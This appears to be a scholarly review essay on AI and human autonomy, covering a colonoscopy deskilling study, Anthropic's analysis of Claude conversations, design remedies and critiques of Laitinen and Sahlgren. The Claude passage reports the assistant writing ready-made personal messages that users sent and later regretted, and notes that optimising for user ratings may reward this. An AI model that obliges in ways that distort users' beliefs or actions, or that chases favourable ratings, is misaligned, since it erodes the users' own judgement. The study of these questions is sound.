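Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that AI systems often violate autonomy because of contingent features, such as opacity or poor performance. They suggest that there is "no intrinsic or necessary tension" between AI and human autonomy, and that better design can therefore protect it. A single useful system that violates nobody's autonomy would prove that the tension is not necessary. It is harder to tell whether designers can remove the conflicts in practice. Two recent studies bear on this question, both of systems that people used openly and that nobody had built to coerce or trick them.

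In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The detector marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. After its introduction, it was active only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction, measuring how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

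The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. With the detector on, it was 25.3% of 734, also below the original rate, though chance could explain that difference. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 because the suspension of a national screening programme let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which affects how much they find. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) adds that differences between the two groups of patients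 probably remain after statistical adjustment.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI makes clinicians less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. In Laitinen and Sahlgren's terms, that would be a failure to exercise a capacity, not damage to it. Finding polyps is also a professional skill, not self-determination in general. Buijsman and colleagues connect the two through "domain-specific autonomy", which requires the competence to pursue one's own aims within a field. A doctor who wants to prevent cancer and misses more adenomas has less of this autonomy. The doctors also had little meta-autonomy, since the date determined whether the detector was on.

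The second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), deals with more personal decisions. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

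These figures measure risk, not harm. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, because they saw each conversation in isolation and people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

Claude most often risked distorting users' actions by writing complete scripts for them. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, sent Claude's wording and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues do not count deference or lost skills as harmful in themselves, since someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still live by their own values. This agrees with Danaher's view that it matters how important the task is.

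Anthropic concludes that these users were "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliged, and that changes to the model are unlikely to solve the problem fully. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion positively more often than conversations in general. Ratings were below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, but not where they had adopted false beliefs. Training an assistant to earn good ratings may therefore make the problem worse.

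Redesigning the assistant would also create a conflict between two of Laitinen and Sahlgren's norms, which require a system to discourage deference and not to interfere with a person's decision about what is best for them. Suppose a user asks for a ready-made message ending a relationship. An assistant that simply writes it encourages deference, but one that insists on discussing the user's values first may be paternalistic. Meta-autonomy offers a partial solution, since the assistant could ask once whether the user wants help thinking it through and then accept the answer. That would not be enough for someone in acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues say such a person's immediate safety should come first, and they found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations.

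### Design remedies

The evidence fits the contingency claim better if "design" includes how people and software divide the work. Buijsman and colleagues take this wider view and argue that changing the algorithm alone cannot solve the problems they describe.

Buijsman and colleagues first recommend warnings that tell people when to doubt a system. They prefer these to the usual technical explanations of AI outputs, which have not helped users tell right outputs from wrong ones. For example, software can warn users that a case is unlike the system's training data. NarxCare can count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet as evidence of addiction, so a separate check could point out prescriptions from vets.

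They also recommend giving people their own task instead of having them correct the machine. Drivers react more slowly the more they trust a self-driving car, but researchers saw no such slowing with systems that only give cues through the pedal and steering wheel. In a 2023 study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and an AI system replaced the usual two radiologists. Each read the scans independently, and a patient was referred if either found something suspicious. Detection improved, and the radiologist still read scans unaided. Colonoscopy would be harder to divide this way because doctors look for and remove polyps in the same procedure.

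Buijsman and colleagues propose protecting people's values through "positive friction", small obstacles that make users stop and reflect. For example, an assistant might ask what the user wants to convey before it drafts a personal message. The researchers acknowledge that this needs more testing. Users may also dislike it, given how favourably Claude's users rated the conversations in which Claude simply did what they asked.

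When people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI, much as pilots and doctors already train to keep up their skills. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this would work. After the detector was introduced, the doctors still performed 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, and the detection rate fell in these unassisted examinations. If AI caused the decline, frequent unassisted work did not prevent it. Deliberate training might do better, but Buijsman and colleagues know of no results on whether it helps people work with a system whose failures are hard to spot.

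## How other researchers used and criticised the paper

A month after the paper appeared, Väänänen and colleagues, the editors of the collection, called it "a good overview of the philosophical literature on human autonomy" in their editorial. They summarised its conclusion as saying that AI systems are not moral agents, but that their designers are responsible for them and should follow norms about autonomy. The summary leaves out the paper's distinction between ought-to-do and ought-to-be norms. The praise was not independent, because the editors were introducing their own collection and Väänänen works at the same university as Laitinen and Sahlgren.

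By 1 February 2024 the paper had 20 citations, according to Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) for Laitinen. That count does not separate works that use the argument from works that only mention it. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, cites the paper once, in a list of 15 references meant to show that the topic is "gaining traction". The list also includes the EU's AI Act, so the citation is little evidence of what Hofmann took from the paper. A group of researchers in Barcelona, whose fields include machine learning and bioethics, has engaged with the paper more closely.

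### The objection that it lacks a technical analysis

In *The forgotten human autonomy in Machine Learning* (2022), Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona credited Laitinen and Sahlgren with making progress on how machine learning affects autonomy. But they objected that the paper "lacks a technical analysis" of how machine learning could serve autonomy better.

The objection is largely fair. Laitinen and Sahlgren do discuss data collection, computation and interface design, but their eight tests describe how a finished system treats people. If a recommender fails the test for manipulation, the team that built it still doesn't know whether to change the data, the training objective or the interface.

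Subías-Beltrán and colleagues say that technologists cannot work with uncertain terms, and reduce autonomy to being well informed and able to make free decisions. This definition is easier to work with than Laitinen and Sahlgren's six parts, but it leaves some of them out. A benefits office could give claimants full information and a free choice and still treat them as unable to run their own lives.

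Non-discrimination, their own example of a well-defined concept, shows that precision helps only so far. Researchers have defined it mathematically in at least three ways. Independence requires a system to give each group favourable results at the same rate. Separation requires equal error rates across groups, and sufficiency requires a given score to mean the same thing for every group. Except in special cases, no system can satisfy all three.

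The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, was about what counts as fair. The news organisation ProPublica objected that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. Definitions of fairness made the disagreement clearer, but people still had to decide which kind mattered in a courtroom. A technical analysis of autonomy would similarly leave people to decide which kind of autonomy matters.

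### Questions for each phase of development

The group next looked for threats to autonomy at each phase of building a machine learning system. In *Respect for Autonomy in the Machine Learning Pipeline*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and colleagues (2023) give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that, until 2020, sorted people by their presumed occupation, sexual orientation and gender. Laitinen and Sahlgren would call this a denial of self-chosen labels. Examining each phase shows that it happened in the data, before anyone had trained a model on it.

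Developers often make a model answer however uncertain it is, and users who cannot see the uncertainty may rely on the answer. As a technical remedy, Subías-Beltrán and colleagues point to rejection algorithms, which withhold an answer when uncertainty passes a set threshold. They also recommend letting recommender systems explore more. A system that relies only on existing data about a user will fit their past choices well but hide options they might have wanted.

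*Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) contains the fullest version. It combines four phases of machine learning with the stages a person goes through to make decisions. The person first builds the competence to decide for themselves. For each decision, they then need to be well informed, form a set of options and choose among them. The combination gives 14 points to check, each with a question for the developers.

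| Phase | What developers do | Points to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world | Decide what the system is for | Users' self-respect; default decisions; people with reduced capacity; excessive confidence in the system |
| Knowledge representation | Turn reality into data and labels | Inaccurate data; range of outcomes; intended audience |
| Model | Choose and train a model | Explanations users can act on; opting out; narrow personalisation; outsourced components |
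| Prediction | Put the system to use and monitor it | Loss of skills; privacy; predictions that influence what they predict |

One question in the first phase comes from Laitinen and Sahlgren's claim that people with a lower capacity for self-determination have a right to take part in governing their own lives. Developers have to say whether the tool suits every age group and medical condition among its intended users and, if not, whom it leaves out and why. A company could give a satisfactory answer by defining its intended users narrowly, but a later question about unintended audiences partly addresses this weakness.

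In the second phase, developers have to say whether the range of outcomes is rich enough for users to define the decisions they face, and how they checked this. Suppose a careers service builds a tool that matches school leavers to one of 40 occupations. A pupil suited to a forty-first will never see it, and may come to believe that no other occupations exist. Training the tool further would not help, because the developers fixed the list when they chose the labels. Laitinen and Sahlgren's model can explain why the pupil is worse off, but the question about outcomes shows developers that they need to change the list.

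Subías-Beltrán and colleagues also draw on Laitinen and Sahlgren in the competence stage, citing them for the idea that becoming autonomous involves building competence and having duties between people. They explain these duties as a person's obligations to others, but in Laitinen and Sahlgren's model the most important duties are those that everyone else has to the person whose autonomy is at stake. A reader who knew only the later paper could think that people must fulfil these duties to count as autonomous.

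Most of the questions in Subías-Beltrán and colleagues' framework have no standard for a good answer. Developers must say whether their system can alter how users see themselves "and if so, how", but almost any social media service can, and the framework does not say which changes are acceptable. Laitinen and Sahlgren's ought-to-be norms, which the framework does not take up, could supply part of the standard. For example, a search engine ought to be such that it does not lead people to think less of themselves because of their race, so an answer reporting that effect would count as a failure.

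The questions from Subías-Beltrán and colleagues also focus on the end user's options and understanding. With a tool like COMPAS, that user is the judge who reads the score, whereas the victim-based approach would include the defendant being scored. The researchers do discuss such tools, and note that the tools' data record rearrests and reconvictions, not reoffending itself.

On the loss of skills, developers must say whether the field demands specialist knowledge and how they ensure users have it. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had enough experience to meet this requirement easily, yet their unassisted detection rate fell. It would be better to ask developers how they will find out if users get worse at the task.

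The 2025 paper addresses its questions to machine learning practitioners, who may not control decisions such as who a product is for. *Asking the right questions* therefore divides responsibility for the answers among the roles in an organisation.

### Paternalism without a paternalist

Hofmann mentions Laitinen and Sahlgren only in passing, but draws a distinction that their test for paternalism does not. Using the standard terms, Hofmann calls interference with a person's means weak paternalism and interference with their ends strong paternalism. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon. A fitness app that withholds a harmful training plan interferes with the means. An app that steers the runner away from marathons because it ranks healthy joints above sporting ambition interferes with the end, which is harder to justify because deciding what to value is central to autonomy.

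The philosopher Michael Kühler has argued that health apps cannot exercise either kind, because they cannot tell whether a user wants health for its own sake or as a means to something else. Hofmann replies that AI systems already predict people's preferences in many fields, so they can plausibly identify means and ends. Hofmann may concede too much to Kühler, because an app can override the runner's means or ends even if it cannot tell them apart, and the runner is no better off for the app's inability to do so.

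Hofmann also says that algorithmic paternalism seems to have no *pater* (father), meaning no agent who intends the interference. Ought-to-be norms apply to unintended interference too, but they don't fully remove the difficulty, because paternalism has to aim at someone's good, and with software that aim has to come from the goals its makers set. Hofmann asks how we can know that a restriction serves the user and not the developer. If an app hides competitors' products "to avoid overwhelming you", its developer may be acting out of self-interest rather than paternalism.

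### Measuring autonomy

Philosophers often divide autonomy into two dimensions. Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs, values and desires are really their own, and agency concerns whether the person can act on them. A music service that never offers jazz reduces a listener's agency a little. If the listener stops wanting jazz as a result, their authenticity may suffer too. This division is simpler than the six-part model, and its two dimensions call for different remedies. Rules against manipulation protect authenticity, while opt-outs and access to services protect agency. However, respect from others and self-respect do not fit neatly into either dimension.

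Whether a system is judged to respect autonomy can depend on which dimension of autonomy is considered. In the same collection as Laitinen and Sahlgren, Hendriks and colleagues discuss software that advises doctors in critical care. According to Väänänen and colleagues' summary of the argument, doctors keep their autonomy even when the software changes their decision, provided that the decision fits their own and their patients' goals and values. This condition mainly concerns authenticity. Laitinen and Sahlgren would also ask whether the doctor had formed a judgement or simply deferred to the software.

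Autonomy is harder to quantify than fairness, partly because whether a desire is someone's own depends on how they regard it. One approach is to ask people how autonomous they feel, as Sankaran and colleagues, also in the collection, did in an online experiment on everyday AI. Väänänen and colleagues report that people found automated decisions on social media particularly threatening to their autonomy, and that explaining the reasons for a decision helped to protect it in car navigation. Such results are useful to designers, but people might also report feeling autonomous while using a skilfully manipulative feed.

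Sharma and colleagues' ratings of conversations with Claude avoid that problem, since they do not depend on what the user noticed. But they cover only part of the six-part model. They would not cover a benefit payment that software wrongly stopped, or a form that gave someone no way to identify themselves. A measure of autonomy as a whole would have to combine very different losses, and somebody would have to decide how much each one counts.

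### Weighing one kind of autonomy against another

Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025) do not cite Laitinen and Sahlgren, but in *Autonomy and Algorithms* they show how this problem arises in practice. Between March and November 2021, they interviewed 11 people in Finnish news media, mostly editors in chief and technologists, about software that personalises the news. They grouped the responses under three conceptions of autonomy: freedom of choice, authenticity, and responsiveness to reasons, which is the ability to understand and act on the reasons that are actually relevant to one's decisions.

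Personalisation affected each aspect of autonomy differently. The interviewees had little objection to readers choosing their own topics, but thought it was different when a machine chose for them. Personalisation could serve authenticity by finding stories that matched a reader's real interests, or damage it by manipulating those interests. It could also weaken responsiveness to reasons, because readers don't always know in advance what they need to know. But some interviewees thought that people who came for the stories they liked would also read the more important news. One editor compared the important news to porridge, which is easier to eat with something tastier.

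These are the views of people who run newsrooms and had an interest in editorial control. The interviews did not measure what happened to readers. The interviewees were comfortable with readers delegating choices to journalists, and even to algorithms that journalists had developed, but were more suspicious of other algorithms. A reader might reasonably want the same transparency from both kinds of algorithm.

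A personalised feed might help readers pursue what they value while narrowing the information and culture they encounter. The six-part model separates these two effects but gives no way to weigh them against each other, and it isn't clear that any model could.

Rydenfelt and colleagues suggest that whether someone counts as autonomous may depend on why we want to know. We may be deciding who is responsible for a choice, whether others may interfere, or what help people need. On their view, a reader who makes an apparently free choice is responsible for the result only if the choice is also authentic and based on good reasons. So a publisher could not excuse a misleading feed just by pointing out that the reader had ticked a box.

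Finland's public broadcaster offered a more practical solution. Its editor in chief said that it gives everyone the main news and other information important to society, and personalises more in matters of taste. This sets a minimum for information, one part of autonomy, and allows more choice above it, so nobody has to measure information and freedom of choice on the same scale. Laitinen and Sahlgren already apply this idea to the range of cultural options. Designers could set similar minimums for other parts of the model, such as a level of explanation or control that they would not reduce for the sake of convenience.

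Someone still has to set the minimum, and an editor who decides what everybody should read could be accused of paternalism. Disclosure partly answers this objection. In 2019 the Finnish Council for Mass Media stated that news organisations should tell their audience, in understandable terms, when they personalise a substantial amount of content. This is stricter than Laitinen and Sahlgren's test for nudges, which requires openness only when someone asks. One of the editors doubted that many readers knew whether their news was personalised.
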